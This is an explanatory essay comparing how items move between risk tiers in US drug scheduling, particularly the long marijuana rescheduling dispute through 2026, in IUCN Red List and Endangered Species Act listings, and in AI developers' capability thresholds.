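# Moving items between risk tiers: drug schedules, endangered species lists and AI capability thresholds

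## What does it mean to move an item between risk tiers?

Regulators often sort a large class of hazards into a few ranked levels, or tiers, and attach a fixed set of rules to each. Drug authorities do this with substances that people may abuse, and conservation bodies do it with species that may die out. Since 2023, companies that build the most capable AI models have done it with those models. An upgrade moves an item to a tier with stricter rules, and a downgrade moves it to a tier with looser rules or off the list. Conservationists call these moves "uplisting" and "downlisting", while drug lawyers speak of "rescheduling". The numbering can be misleading. A drug that goes from Schedule II to Schedule I has been upgraded, because Schedule I is the strictest.

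Without tiers, officials would have to work out the right rules for each item from scratch. Those rules would fit the item more closely, but writing them would be slow, and a manufacturer or landowner could hardly know in advance what to expect. With tiers, officials decide once what each level of risk requires, and afterwards they argue only about where an item belongs. Tiers are also useful when there are many items to deal with. *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2025 assessors had ranked 172,620 species on the Red List, the most widely used global list of extinction risk, and that 48,646 of them were threatened. By July 2026 the threatened total had passed 49,500 (GDA, *Actualización de la Lista Roja eleva a más de 49.500 las especies*, 2026). Other people can also build on an existing ranking. Governments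 draw on the Red List when they choose which species to protect by law, and donors use it when they allocate money.

Risk is continuous, but tiers divide it into blocks, so two nearly identical items can fall under very different rules. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the Red List, writes in its guidelines for assessors that the boundaries between categories are necessarily subjective, because no theory can show where to divide a continuum (IUCN, 2024). The boundaries are instead chosen for practical reasons, such as whether each category ends up with a useful share of species. An item in the wrong tier also stays there until somebody moves it, so how long the mistake lasts depends on the rules for moving items.

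The consequences of being placed in a tier vary across the three systems. In the U.S. Code's *Drug Abuse Prevention and Control* (2015), the sections on the drug schedules are followed by sections on the registration of manufacturers, distributors and dispensers, and on labelling and packaging. A Red List category has no legal force of its own, as Discover Wildlife's *The IUCN Red List* explains, but it can make some conservation funds available. A place on a national list may automatically bring a hunting ban or habitat protection. For an AI model, a tier brings safeguards, which are the security measures, usage restrictions and monitoring that the developer applies.

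### The ranked lists

Congress created five schedules of drugs in the Controlled Substances Act of 1970. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority To Control; Standards and Schedules* (2024), the government may normally place a drug in a schedule only after making specific findings about its potential for abuse, its accepted medical use in the United States, and its safety or the dependence it causes. Schedule I drugs have a high potential for abuse, no currently accepted medical use and no accepted safety even under medical supervision. Schedule II drugs also have a high potential for abuse, but they have an accepted medical use. Congress originally put heroin in Schedule I and fentanyl in Schedule II. The definitions contain no numerical cut-offs, and those below Schedule II are comparative. A Schedule IV drug has a low potential for abuse relative to the drugs in Schedule III, and a Schedule V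 drug has a low potential relative to those in Schedule IV.

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 lists a species as endangered if it is in danger of extinction throughout all or a significant part of its range, and as threatened if it is likely to become endangered in the foreseeable future. The Act's ban on killing or capturing covers endangered animals automatically, but the government decides by rule which protections to apply to threatened ones. CITES, the treaty on international trade in wild animals and plants, has three appendices. Appendix I holds species threatened with extinction, and the treaty bans nearly all commercial trade in them. Appendix II holds species that uncontrolled trade could endanger, and exporters need a permit to ship them. Appendix III holds species that one country already protects and wants other countries' help in protecting.

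The Red List has more categories and covers the whole world. Its categories run from Least Concern through Near Threatened, Vulnerable, Endangered and Critically Endangered to Extinct in the Wild and Extinct, with two more for species that lack adequate data or haven't been evaluated. IUCN calls species "threatened" if they are Vulnerable, Endangered or Critically Endangered, a broader meaning than in American law. Assessors test a species against five numerical criteria, including population decline, small range and small population. A species needs to meet only one criterion to qualify for a category, and if the criteria point to different categories, assessors use the most serious one.

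A drug schedule ranks dangers and a species list ranks things to protect, but both restrict what people can do, such as sell a sedative or clear a forest. Some people therefore gain from a downgrade and others have reason to resist it, and the body that decides between them needs much the same kinds of rules in both cases.

For AI, the developers began the ranking. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on dangerous capabilities and what it will do about them. It contains capability thresholds, which describe levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) reports that Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, that eleven other companies have followed, and that the frameworks served as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*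 (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can give meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training in making a known biological or chemical weapon, and Critical if, for instance, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A model at High needs safeguards against misuse before release, and one at Critical needs safeguards during development as well. OpenAI undertook to halt further development of a model at Critical until it had specified what adequate safeguards would be. Not every framework keeps a series of tiers like this, and in February 2026 Anthropic stopped specifying safeguards for levels beyond the next one.

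### Four reasons for a move

A change of tier looks the same on the list whatever lies behind it, but the causes differ, and they call for different evidence.

Sometimes an item moves between tiers because the item itself has changed. In December 2026 IUCN moved the sei whale from Endangered to Vulnerable on the grounds that its population had grown. Nitnaware's *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery* reports IUCN's estimate that the population has risen from around 15,000 mature animals in the mid-1970s, when hunting stopped across most of the whale's range, to around 45,000. These figures are rough because sei whales keep to deep water and are hard to count.

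In other cases, only knowledge of the item has changed. IUCN uses two invented species to show how it distinguishes these cases from genuine changes. Each species starts as Endangered with an estimated 150 individuals and moves to Vulnerable when a new estimate puts it at 400, above the 250 that divides the categories. In the first species, the known population had grown from 150 to 350, and surveyors had also found an overlooked group of 50. The growth alone would have carried the species past 250, so assessors record a genuine change. In the second, the known population had grown only from 150 to 200, and the overlooked group numbered 200. Assessors record this move as new information because the growth alone would not have reached 250 and the species should have been listed as Vulnerable all along.

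A third possibility is that the criteria have changed but the item hasn't. Anthropic's framework used to have a threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and a higher one for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. The February 2026 version has a single threshold, for a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Williams and Freund identify this with the old higher threshold. A model that could do the entry-level researcher's work but not produce that acceleration would therefore have crossed a threshold under the previous version, but would not cross one under the new version.

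IUCN has been much more reluctant to change its criteria. It has kept the same thresholds since 2001 because revising them could make old and new assessments impossible to compare and would disrupt every national system that borrows from them. But it has often changed its guidance, which can also move a species between categories. Akçakaya and colleagues note that until 2022, assessors could list a low-risk species as Near Threatened because it depended on conservation work. IUCN then ended the practice, though the overview in its 2024 guidelines still carries the older description. A species listed for that reason may drop to Least Concern with no change in its population.

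Finally, an item may move because its surroundings have changed. In April 2026 IUCN announced that the emperor penguin was now Endangered. *Emperor penguin and Antarctic fur seal now Endangered due to climate change* (IUCN, 2026) bases the move on a projection that changes in sea ice will halve the population by the 2080s. The Antarctic fur seal became Endangered in the same update, after it had already lost half its population since 2000. IUCN does not separate changes in a species from changes in its surroundings. When volcanic eruptions on Montserrat destroyed two-thirds of the remaining forest of a native oriole, assessors recorded the bird's move to a higher-risk category as a genuine change, the same code they use for a recovery in numbers. The distinction is hard to draw for species, since an end to whaling is also a change in surroundings. We can still distinguish moves based on a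 count of animals from moves based on a forecast about their habitat.

The line is much clearer for drugs. A molecule does not change, so when a drug moves, the cause has to be new evidence about its effects, a new rule, or a change in how people use it. Schedule I and Schedule II differ mainly in whether the drug has an accepted medical use, and that can change while the drug's potential for abuse stays the same. AI models fall between drugs and species. A finished model stays the same until its developer trains it further, but users may connect it to new tools, and the tools people could use instead also improve. OpenAI dealt with part of this in its biological threshold by comparing the help a model gives a novice with the help available from 2021 tools. If the baseline moved each year, the same model would seem to add less and less as other AI systems spread.

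The Red List already uses these distinctions to decide how soon a species changes category. A species that has really recovered must stay below the criteria for its old category for five years before it moves down, whereas a species that was in the wrong category from the start moves at once. Anyone measuring whether wildlife is doing better or worse also has to exclude moves that reflect only new knowledge or new criteria. National Red List's *The ‘back casting’ approach & retrospective adjustments* recommends doing this by revising the earlier categories using current information.

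### Terms for describing a move

The evidence standard is the strength and kind of evidence required to move an item. It can differ within a single list. IUCN assessors may list a species as Endangered on the best available evidence, including inference and projection if they state and justify them. They may list it as Extinct only when there is no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died, which they presume only after exhaustive surveys have found no individuals.

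The burden of proof is the duty to make the case, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose studies leave it unclear whether a sedative belongs in a looser schedule. The drug stays where it is if the manufacturer has to justify the move, but it moves down if the regulator has to justify the stricter schedule.

A petition is a formal request from outside the deciding body to move an item; American drug law lets "any interested party" file one. Lag is the time between the evidence or the request and the move taking effect. A hazard stays under rules that are too loose when an upgrade is slow, and a slow downgrade keeps people under restrictions that the risk no longer justifies. Some regimes reduce the lag in upgrades with a provisional upgrade, a temporary move to a stricter tier while officials study the question.

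Engineers use the word hysteresis for a gap between the point at which a system switches one way and the point at which it switches back. A thermostat that turns a heater on at 18 degrees and off at 20 has such a gap, which keeps the heater from constantly switching on and off. On a risk list, hysteresis means that the threshold for moving down is lower than the threshold for moving up. If a regulator upgrades items at a risk score of 70 and downgrades them only below 50, an item that wavers between 65 and 75 moves up once and stays there. IUCN's five-year wait serves a similar purpose. The threshold is the same in both directions, but a species has to remain on the safer side of it for five years before it moves down.

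Such a wait protects a population whose numbers fluctuate, but it does less for one whose recovery depends on conservation work that the downgrade may end. The woylie, a small Australian marsupial, moved from Endangered to a lower-risk category in 1996, and its population soon fell by 90 per cent. IUCN reclassified it as Critically Endangered in 2008. Mongabay's *Study highlights dangers of declaring conservation success too soon* (2025) reports the inference that conservation efforts had stopped too early, which the sequence of events supports but doesn't prove. Akçakaya and colleagues respond to such concerns by pointing out that IUCN never meant the Red List to be the only guide to where conservation money goes. Conservationists did intervene again for the woylie, and it moved down to Near Threatened in 2024.

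## How is a drug moved from one schedule to another?

In the United States, the Attorney General has the power to move a drug between schedules and has delegated it to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the Justice Department's agency for drug policing and licensing. Ordinarily, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) must evaluate the science before DEA may begin proceedings. govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* contains the two sections of the Controlled Substances Act that govern a move, one on the procedure and one on the findings required for each schedule. The steps are largely the same whether a drug moves to a stricter schedule or a looser one.

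### The ordinary procedure

DEA may start the process itself or at the request of HHS, and any interested party may petition for a move. DEA first gathers data and asks HHS for a scientific and medical evaluation. The Act requires this step before DEA controls a new drug or removes one from the schedules entirely, and DEA also asks when considering a transfer between schedules. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of HHS, does most of the evaluation. HHS must answer in writing within "a reasonable time", which the Act doesn't define.

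Both departments work from the same eight factors:

1. the drug's actual or relative potential for abuse
2. scientific evidence of its pharmacological effect
3. the state of current scientific knowledge about it
4. how people have abused it in the past and how they abuse it now
5. how widespread, long-lasting and serious that abuse is
6. any danger it poses to public health
7. its tendency to cause psychological or physical dependence
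8. whether it is an immediate precursor of a drug already on the schedules

The Act gives these factors no weights and sets no passing score. Two officials could agree on all eight and still choose different schedules.

HHS's evaluation binds DEA on scientific and medical matters, and if HHS recommends against controlling a drug, DEA may not control it. HHS cannot force DEA to schedule a drug, however, because DEA must still decide whether all the data amount to substantial evidence of a potential for abuse. In April 2024 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, concluded that the evaluation stops being binding once formal rulemaking begins, though DEA still owes it significant deference. Hasse (2026), in *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork*, reports that the Government Accountability Office,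 the auditor that works for Congress, found DEA aligned with HHS in all 84 cases that reached a final decision. That count excludes cases without a final decision, and disagreement between the agencies could be one reason a case stalls.

DEA must next make the findings required for the proposed schedule. For Schedule III, it must find that the drug has less potential for abuse than the drugs in Schedules I and II, that it has a currently accepted medical use, and that abusing it may lead to moderate or low physical dependence or high psychological dependence. To remove a drug from the schedules entirely, DEA must find that it doesn't meet the requirements of any schedule.

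The definitions don't cover a drug with no accepted medical use and only a modest potential for abuse, because Schedules II to V all require an accepted medical use and Schedule I requires a high potential for abuse. DEA has kept such drugs in Schedule I. The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit) remarked in 1977 that this result did not seem inevitable, but the practice has continued. As a result, an attempt to move a drug out of Schedule I usually depends on whether the drug has an accepted medical use.

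DEA then publishes a proposed rule and takes written comments. Anyone the rule would harm may ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge at DEA, where witnesses testify under oath and the parties cross-examine them. DEA has the burden of proof when it proposes the rule. The judge sends a recommendation to the head of DEA, who may reject it, and DEA then publishes a final rule. People aggrieved by the decision can take it to the appeals court where they live or do business, or to the D.C. Circuit, as New Directions' *Petition for Review* (2026) does in one of the marijuana cases below. The court accepts DEA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

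### Faster routes

A new street drug can spread much faster than this procedure runs. Since 1984, DEA has been able to place a substance in Schedule I temporarily if it finds this necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". This power covers substances that are not on any schedule or have no current approval as medicines. DEA cannot use it to loosen controls.

DEA publishes a notice of its intention, informs HHS, and may issue the order thirty days later. It has to consider only the pattern of abuse, the scope of abuse and the risk to public health. It can leave out the evidence on the drug's pharmacology, its tendency to cause dependence and the state of scientific knowledge, which takes longest to produce. DEA must consider any comments from HHS but isn't bound by them. The order lapses after two years, though DEA may extend it by one year if it has begun a full proceeding.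 Congress lengthened these periods in 2012 from one year and six months, respectively.

No one can ask a court to review a temporary order directly, although the Supreme Court held in *Touby v. United States* (1991) that a criminal defendant may challenge one at trial. The thirty days' notice is therefore the main protection against a mistake, and it has worked at least once. In August 2016 DEA announced that it would put two compounds from kratom, a Southeast Asian leaf that people take for pain and opioid withdrawal, in Schedule I. The agency withdrew the notice in October after many people objected.

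Congress added a quicker route for new medicines in 2015. When FDA approves a medicine that people might abuse and HHS recommends Schedule II, III, IV or V, DEA has 90 days to issue a rule that takes effect at once. The rule still requires the HHS evaluation and all the findings, but comments and any hearing come after it takes effect.

Scheduling under a treaty skips far more of the usual process. If treaty obligations that were in force on 27 October 1970 require control of a drug, the Attorney General issues an order placing it in whichever schedule he "deems most appropriate to carry out such obligations". He doesn't have to make findings, get an HHS evaluation or hold a hearing, and the order doesn't expire. DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), the order that moved medical marijuana, cites a precedent from 2018, when DEA used the treaty power to put FDA-approved cannabidiol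 medicines with no more than 0.1 per cent THC in Schedule V. Cannabidiol is a non-intoxicating compound in cannabis, and THC is the compound that causes intoxication.

Congress can also bypass this procedure by passing a law. In 2018 it removed hemp, defined as cannabis with no more than 0.3 per cent delta-9-THC by dry weight, from the legal definition of marijuana. In November 2025 it passed a narrower definition of hemp that counts all forms of THC, due to take effect a year later. Once it takes effect, products that meet only the 2018 definition will legally be marijuana again, without any agency making a finding about them.

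### What counts as accepted medical use

The Act doesn't define "currently accepted medical use", so the agencies have had to define it themselves. DEA's first definition included criteria such as general availability. In 1991 the D.C. Circuit sent it back, asking how a Schedule I drug could ever become generally available when its schedule prevents that. In March 1992 DEA replaced it with a five-part test, and a drug must pass every part. The drug's chemistry must be known and reproducible, adequate studies must address its safety, adequate and well-controlled studies must prove that it works, qualified experts must accept it, and the scientific evidence must be widely available.

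This five-part test comes close to what FDA requires before it approves a new medicine. Cannabis has difficulty passing because it contains hundreds of compounds in proportions that vary between strains, and a drug whose chemistry isn't reproducible fails the test no matter how many patients it helps. Schedule I status also makes the necessary trials harder to run. DEA last applied the test to marijuana in 2016 and found that it met none of the five parts.

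HHS used a different test in 2023. It asked whether licensed health practitioners had widespread current experience with the drug under state medical programmes, and whether at least one of the medical uses had some credible scientific support. HHS answered yes to both. It counted more than 30,000 practitioners authorised to recommend marijuana to over six million registered patients, and it found credible support for treating pain, nausea and vomiting, and loss of appetite caused by illness.

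The answer for marijuana changed mostly because the evidence standard changed. The plant itself had hardly changed in seven years, though more states had set up medical programmes. The new test counted that medical practice as evidence, which the old one had not, and it required only "some" credible support for efficacy instead of proof. Marijuana could therefore pass the new test without any additional controlled trials.

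The Office of Legal Counsel defended the switch in its 2024 opinion, calling the five-part test "impermissibly narrow". It argued that Congress had written "accepted medical use", not "FDA approval", and that a drug can have the first without the second. Opponents can cite D.C. Circuit rulings from 1994 and 2013 that upheld denials under the older test, though the court found only that DEA's reading was permissible, not that the law required it. A stronger objection is that widespread experience may partly reflect a drug's popularity, because legislators and voters create state programmes, often with little regard to clinical trials. The new test's requirement of credible scientific support is meant to exclude popular but useless remedies, but it is a loose requirement.

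Opponents challenged the standard HHS had adopted at the 2026 hearing on marijuana. According to Law360's *Marijuana Rescheduling Critics Assail Government's Standard*, DEA replied that they could not use an agency hearing to do so. On that view, opponents could dispute the evidence under the standard at the hearing but would have to challenge the standard itself in court.

### Marijuana, 1972 to 2026

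Congress put marijuana in Schedule I when it passed the Act in 1970. In May 1972 the National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws (NORML) petitioned to remove it from the schedules or move it to Schedule V. DEA's predecessor refused to accept the petition, arguing that the treaties gave it no choice, and in 1974 the D.C. Circuit ordered the agency to reconsider. In 1977 the court ruled that DEA had to obtain the health department's evaluation first, and it intervened a third time in 1980. DEA held full hearings between 1986 and 1988. Its judge, Francis Young, recommended Schedule II, but the head of DEA rejected the recommendation in December 1989. After the case went to court once more, DEA denied the petition in 1992, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the denial in 1994.

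Later petitioners fared no better, though they waited less.

| Petitioner | Filed | DEA's final denial | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORML | May 1972 | March 1992 | 19 years 10 months |
| Jon Gettman, a former NORML director | July 1995 | March 2001 | 5 years 8 months |
| Coalition for Rescheduling Cannabis | October 2002 | June 2011 | 8 years 8 months |
| Bryan Krumm, a nurse practitioner | December 2009 | August 2016 | 6 years 8 months |
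| Governors of Rhode Island and Washington | November 2011 | August 2016 | 4 years 8 months |

The move that eventually succeeded began in October 2022, when President Biden asked HHS and the Attorney General to review marijuana's schedule. HHS recommended Schedule III on 29 August 2023.

Besides applying its new test of medical use, HHS had to show that marijuana was less liable to abuse than the drugs in Schedules I and II. Patterns of use made this harder to show, because more Americans use marijuana than any other federally illegal drug in the comparison, and 30 per cent of those who use it nonmedically do so on 20 or more days a month. HHS relied instead on outcomes such as emergency visits, hospital admissions and overdose deaths. Marijuana ranked at or near the bottom on many of these measures, while heroin, oxycodone and cocaine were usually at the top. HHS also found marijuana withdrawal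 relatively mild, with symptoms that peak within two to six days and are comparable to those of tobacco withdrawal. It conceded that the rankings varied between databases and often didn't match the other drugs' existing schedules. A comparison with Schedule II is less informative if the drugs in it aren't consistently worse than those in Schedule III, and HHS ultimately relied on its judgement of the data as a whole.

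The Justice Department published the proposed rule on 21 May 2024. The Attorney General signed it himself, and according to its text, DEA had not yet decided on the right schedule. DEA still had to defend the rule at the hearing. More than 160 people and organisations asked to take part, and DEA's administrator chose 25, including both supporters and opponents. Two supporters, the cannabis grower Village Farms and a veterans' group called Hemp for Victory, accused DEA of working against its own proposal and tried to have the agency removed from the case. Their appeal led the judge to halt the proceedings on 13 January 2025, before any witness had testified on the merits. A second DEA notice under the title *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026) records that the case was still on hold when the judge retired, and that DEA cancelled it in April 2026 to start again.

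In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to finish rescheduling marijuana as quickly as the law allowed. By April he was complaining that officials were "slow-walking" it, according to the FDA Law Blog (2026). Days later the acting Attorney General, Todd Blanche, signed two measures. One set a date for the new hearing on marijuana as a whole. The other used the treaty power to move some marijuana to Schedule III at once, effective 28 April 2026.

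#### The order of April 2026

The order covers marijuana in FDA-approved medicines and marijuana under a state medical licence. Everything else stays in Schedule I, including recreational marijuana, unlicensed crops and synthetic THC. A drug's schedule under this order therefore depends on who holds it as well as on what it is, so the same flower can be in Schedule III in a licensed dispensary and in Schedule I in an unlicensed shop.

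The downgrade has large practical effects. Gibson Dunn's *DEA Downschedules State Medical Marijuana to Schedule III* (2026) explains that businesses registered with DEA may make and sell a Schedule III drug, while federal law bans all commercial production and sale of Schedule I drugs. Licensed sellers can also deduct ordinary business expenses on their federal taxes, which the tax code forbids for anyone trafficking in Schedule I or II drugs. Researchers with the right registration may buy from state licensees.

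Blanche reasoned that US treaty obligations allowed him to choose Schedule III without findings or a hearing. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, a 1961 UN treaty, obliges the United States to control cannabis, and the Act tells the Attorney General to choose the schedule most appropriate for meeting such obligations. The Office of Legal Counsel had concluded in 2024 that Schedule III would meet most of them, and DEA could cover the rest by regulation, for instance by requiring import and export permits.

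Opponents of legalisation, two doctors, a would-be cannabis drug company and three states challenged the order in the D.C. Circuit in May. Nebraska, Indiana and Louisiana's *Petition for Review* (2026) argues that the order breaches both the Act and the treaty, though Louisiana later dropped out. According to Ropes & Gray's *Clearing the Haze* (2026), the challengers say the order invents a hybrid schedule that Congress never authorised, combining Schedule III status with the kind of quotas and permits used for Schedules I and II. They also say that it treats chemically identical products differently, and that a decision of such economic and political weight needs clear authority from Congress.

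Their most serious argument rests on the 1977 NORML ruling. They read it to mean that the treaty power has a limited purpose and cannot take marijuana below Schedule II unless the treaty itself requires that. DEA replies in the order that the 1977 court relied on legislative history over plain text, and that in any case, in 2023 HHS supplied the kind of evaluation the court had found missing. This reply addresses the missing evaluation but not the missing hearing. It also doesn't explain why a clause meant to ensure that the country controls drugs strictly enough should be used to loosen control of one. To justify that use, the government relies on the wording of the statute, which leaves the choice of schedule to the Attorney General, and on the 2018 cannabidiol order, which also moved a cannabis product down.

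The government also argues that the challengers have no right to sue. According to Harris Sliwoski's *Medical Marijuana Schedule III Litigation*, the government claims that one of them, the National Drug and Alcohol Screening Association, is only speculating about how employers will behave. If the court agrees about every challenger, the order will stand without a ruling on whether it was lawful.

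#### The second hearing and the autumn of 2026

The hearing on the general rule ran from 29 June to 15 July 2026. DEA admitted seven outside participants, all of whom appear to have opposed the rule. It turned away supporters because its regulations limit the hearing to people "adversely affected or aggrieved" by a proposal, and a downgrade doesn't harm someone who wants it. NORML objected that it qualified because it wants marijuana removed from the schedules entirely and considers Schedule III a bad outcome. The judge, Derek Julius, left DEA's choices in place.

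In 2024, supporters took part in the hearing but doubted that DEA would argue for its own rule. In 2026, DEA argued for it without outside allies. *Marijuana Rescheduling* (Hasse, 2026) describes a 50-page closing brief in which DEA attacked the credibility of nearly every opposing witness. The brief mentioned DEA's own pharmacologist once, while the opponents' brief cited her 25 times. The arrangement gave opponents a full chance to test the government's evidence, but it left nobody to argue that Schedule III was still too strict. The screening association was among the seven participants, which means that DEA accepted it as a party the rule would harm. Meanwhile, the Justice Department was telling the D.C. Circuit that the April order did the association no concrete injury. These positions are in tension, although the two legal tests of harm differ.

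On 9 September the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the April order while the case continues. Cannabis Business Times' *Federal Court Denies Anti-Rescheduling Parties’ Motion to Stay Schedule III Cannabis Order* quotes the judges' finding that the challengers had not met "the stringent requirements for a stay". The decision was not a ruling on the merits, but it matters in practice because reversing the order would become more disruptive each month. Medical cannabis companies have been applying for DEA registration, and two large ones have restructured and listed their shares in New York.

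In September the Government Accountability Office published a report on drug scheduling that found gaps in the process but made no finding about cannabis. Three opponents cited the report in asking Julius to reopen the hearing, and on 29 September he paused the case to consider their request. NORML's *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026) reports that he refused in October but allowed further briefs. Angell's *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (2026) reports that in those briefs DEA denied that the gaps undermined its proposal, while the opponents insisted that they did. In early November, Julius had not yet issued his recommendation, and the rule for marijuana as a whole was still a proposal, two and a half years after its publication.

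On 24 November, the challengers filed a brief calling the April order an "audacious agency overreach" (Angell, 2026, *Marijuana Opponents Say Trump's 'Audacious' Rescheduling Move Is Illegal*). Cannabis companies were also suing over the restrictions that DEA had attached to the move. *Marijuana Companies File New Briefs In Challenges To DEA's Rescheduling Restrictions* (Angell, 2026) describes a dispute over guidance from late October, which DEA maintained had "changed nothing". A court then blocked DEA's medical cannabis restrictions, according to the headline of Angell's 27 November newsletter, *Court blocks DEA medical cannabis restrictions* (2026).

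### The United Nations layer

Two UN treaties limit where national governments can place a drug by setting minimum controls. The Single Convention covers drugs including cannabis, opium and coca. The Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971 covers mostly synthetic drugs, but also THC. A member country or the World Health Organization (WHO) can propose a change to either treaty's schedules. WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence, a panel of outside specialists, reviews the evidence. WHO then sends a recommendation to the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 UN member states, which votes on it.

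The UN drug treaties divide the work between WHO and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs much as American law divides it between HHS and DEA. Under the 1971 treaty, WHO decides medical and scientific questions, but the Commission may also weigh social, economic and administrative ones, and it needs a two-thirds majority to change a drug's schedule. Under the 1961 treaty, a simple majority is enough, but the Commission can only accept WHO's recommendation or leave the schedule unchanged.

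The Single Convention orders its schedules differently from American law. Drugs in its Schedule I are subject to the standard set of strict controls. Schedule IV lists the Schedule I drugs that the treaty treats as especially dangerous and of little medical value, and the treaty calls for further restrictions on them. Cannabis was in both schedules. The expert committee reviewed cannabis in 2018 and found that it had shown some therapeutic potential and didn't carry the same risk of death as most other Schedule IV drugs, such as fentanyl analogues. The committee recommended removing cannabis from Schedule IV and keeping it in Schedule I.

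The Commission put off the decision for almost two years, then accepted the recommendation on 2 December 2020 by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention. The United States voted in favour. The Commission accepted none of the committee's other cannabis proposals, including one to exempt cannabidiol preparations with very little THC.

The vote removed an official judgement that cannabis had little medical value, but it left most of governments' duties in place because those come from Schedule I of the treaty. Governments must still license growers and manufacturers, set quotas, require prescriptions and issue a permit for each import or export. A government agency must also buy the crop, which is why the American order of April 2026 has the DEA buy licensed growers' harvests at a nominal price and sell them back. Taking marijuana off the American schedules entirely, as NORML has wanted since 1972,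 would remove the legal basis for most of these controls. Congress would then have to put them in another law or leave the country in breach of the treaty.

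## How is a species moved on, off or within a threatened list?

In October 2025 IUCN moved the green turtle from Endangered to Least Concern, the lowest category of risk. The move did not change the turtle's status under US law, which since 2016 has listed three populations of the species as endangered and eight as threatened, or under CITES, which keeps all sea turtles in Appendix I. IUCN estimates how likely a whole species is to die out. The US government decides whether a species, or a distinct population of one, needs legal protection, and the members of CITES decide how far to restrict trade in it.

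### The Endangered Species Act

The Secretary of the Interior makes most listing decisions through the Fish and Wildlife Service (FWS). The Secretary of Commerce handles most marine species through the National Marine Fisheries Service. Under the U.S. Code's *Determination of endangered species and threatened species*, they must make each decision by regulation, so a move is a published rule that a court can review. The detailed procedure is in the eCFR's *Listing Endangered and Threatened Species and Designating Critical Habitat*. An agency lists a species if any of five factors, alone or combined, makes it endangered or threatened:

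1. present or threatened destruction or shrinking of its habitat or range
2. overuse by people, whether for trade, recreation, science or education
3. disease or predators
4. weak protection under existing laws and regulations
5. other natural or man-made factors affecting its survival

The factors are unweighted, and the regulations set no minimum population. A species with thousands of individuals left can be endangered if its habitat is disappearing, while a rare plant on a well-protected cliff may not qualify for listing.

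The agency must rely on "the best scientific and commercial data available". "Commercial" here means data about trade, not the costs of listing. Because the data need only be "available", the agency doesn't have to commission new research and can't wait for scientific certainty, but it may not ignore better data that it already has. DEA's 1992 test for drugs required much more, including well-controlled studies, which are impossible to run for extinction.

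After publishing a proposal, the agency notifies the affected states and counties, takes comments for at least 60 days and holds a public hearing if anyone requests one in time. Unlike a DEA hearing, this hearing is informal and has no sworn witnesses or cross-examination. Outsiders may petition for a move in either direction.

In an emergency that poses a significant risk to a species, the agency can skip these steps and issue a rule that takes effect on publication. The rule lapses after 240 days unless the agency completes the ordinary procedure by then, and the agency must withdraw it sooner if the evidence turns out not to support it. In April 2022 FWS used this power for the Dixie Valley toad, which lives only in a group of spring-fed wetlands in Nevada, next to the site of a planned geothermal plant. FWS listed the toad permanently in December, just as the emergency rule ran out.

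#### Moving down

The agency must review every listed species at least once every five years to see whether it belongs in a different tier. To move a species after a review, the agency still has to propose a rule. It may delist a species that is extinct or has recovered. It may also delist one if new information shows that it never met the definition of endangered or threatened, or that it isn't a separate species.

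The agency applies the same five factors to a downgrade as to a listing, with no extra margin of safety. However, the fourth factor, whether existing regulation is adequate, makes delisting harder than this suggests. Delisting removes the Act's own protections, so the agency has to ask whether the species would be safe under the remaining laws.

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2026) moved the rough popcornflower from endangered to threatened because it was no longer in danger of extinction but was still likely to become endangered. The agency also removed the northeastern bulrush from the list that year, after finding that the threats to it had disappeared or shrunk enough. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, *Title 16, §1533*, the government must monitor a recovered species for at least five years and act quickly if problems return.

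Agencies also write recovery plans with measurable goals, but the goals aren't binding. FWS delisted the West Virginia northern flying squirrel in 2008 although the squirrel had not met the goals in its plan. The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in 2012, holding that the plan was guidance and that the five factors were the legal test.

*USFWS finalizes additional ESA reforms* (Fortozo, 2026) quotes Interior Secretary Doug Burgum's complaint that nearly 97 per cent of species ever listed under the Endangered Species Act are still on the list. Burgum takes this as a sign of failure, but the figure would be much the same if the Act were keeping alive species that need many decades to recover. Some species may need protection indefinitely because most of their habitat is permanently lost.

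#### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 the two agencies proposed new tests for listing and delisting. One change, set out in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Listing Endangered and Threatened Species* (2025), would delete the instruction to decide "without reference to possible economic or other impacts". The first Trump administration dropped that phrase in 2019 and the Biden administration restored it in 2024, according to Defenders of Wildlife's *Endangered Species Act Regulations Part 2* (2024). Deleting it again would remove an explicit ban on considering those impacts, but agencies would still have to decide "solely" on scientific and commercial information about the species' status. Environmental Science Associates' *Eroding the Federal Endangered Species Act* (2025) therefore overstates the change when it interprets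 the proposal as requiring agencies to consider economic impacts when they list a species.

The proposal would also redefine the foreseeable future, on which the definition of a threatened species depends. It now extends as far as agencies can make "reasonably reliable predictions", but would extend only as far as they can determine that both the threats and the species' responses to them are likely. The agencies used the same wording in 2019 and took "likely" to mean more likely than not, according to *Final Rules Changing Endangered Species Act Regulations* (2022). On that reading, species whose main threat is a slow change in climate would be harder to list, because both the threat and the response become less certain further into the future.

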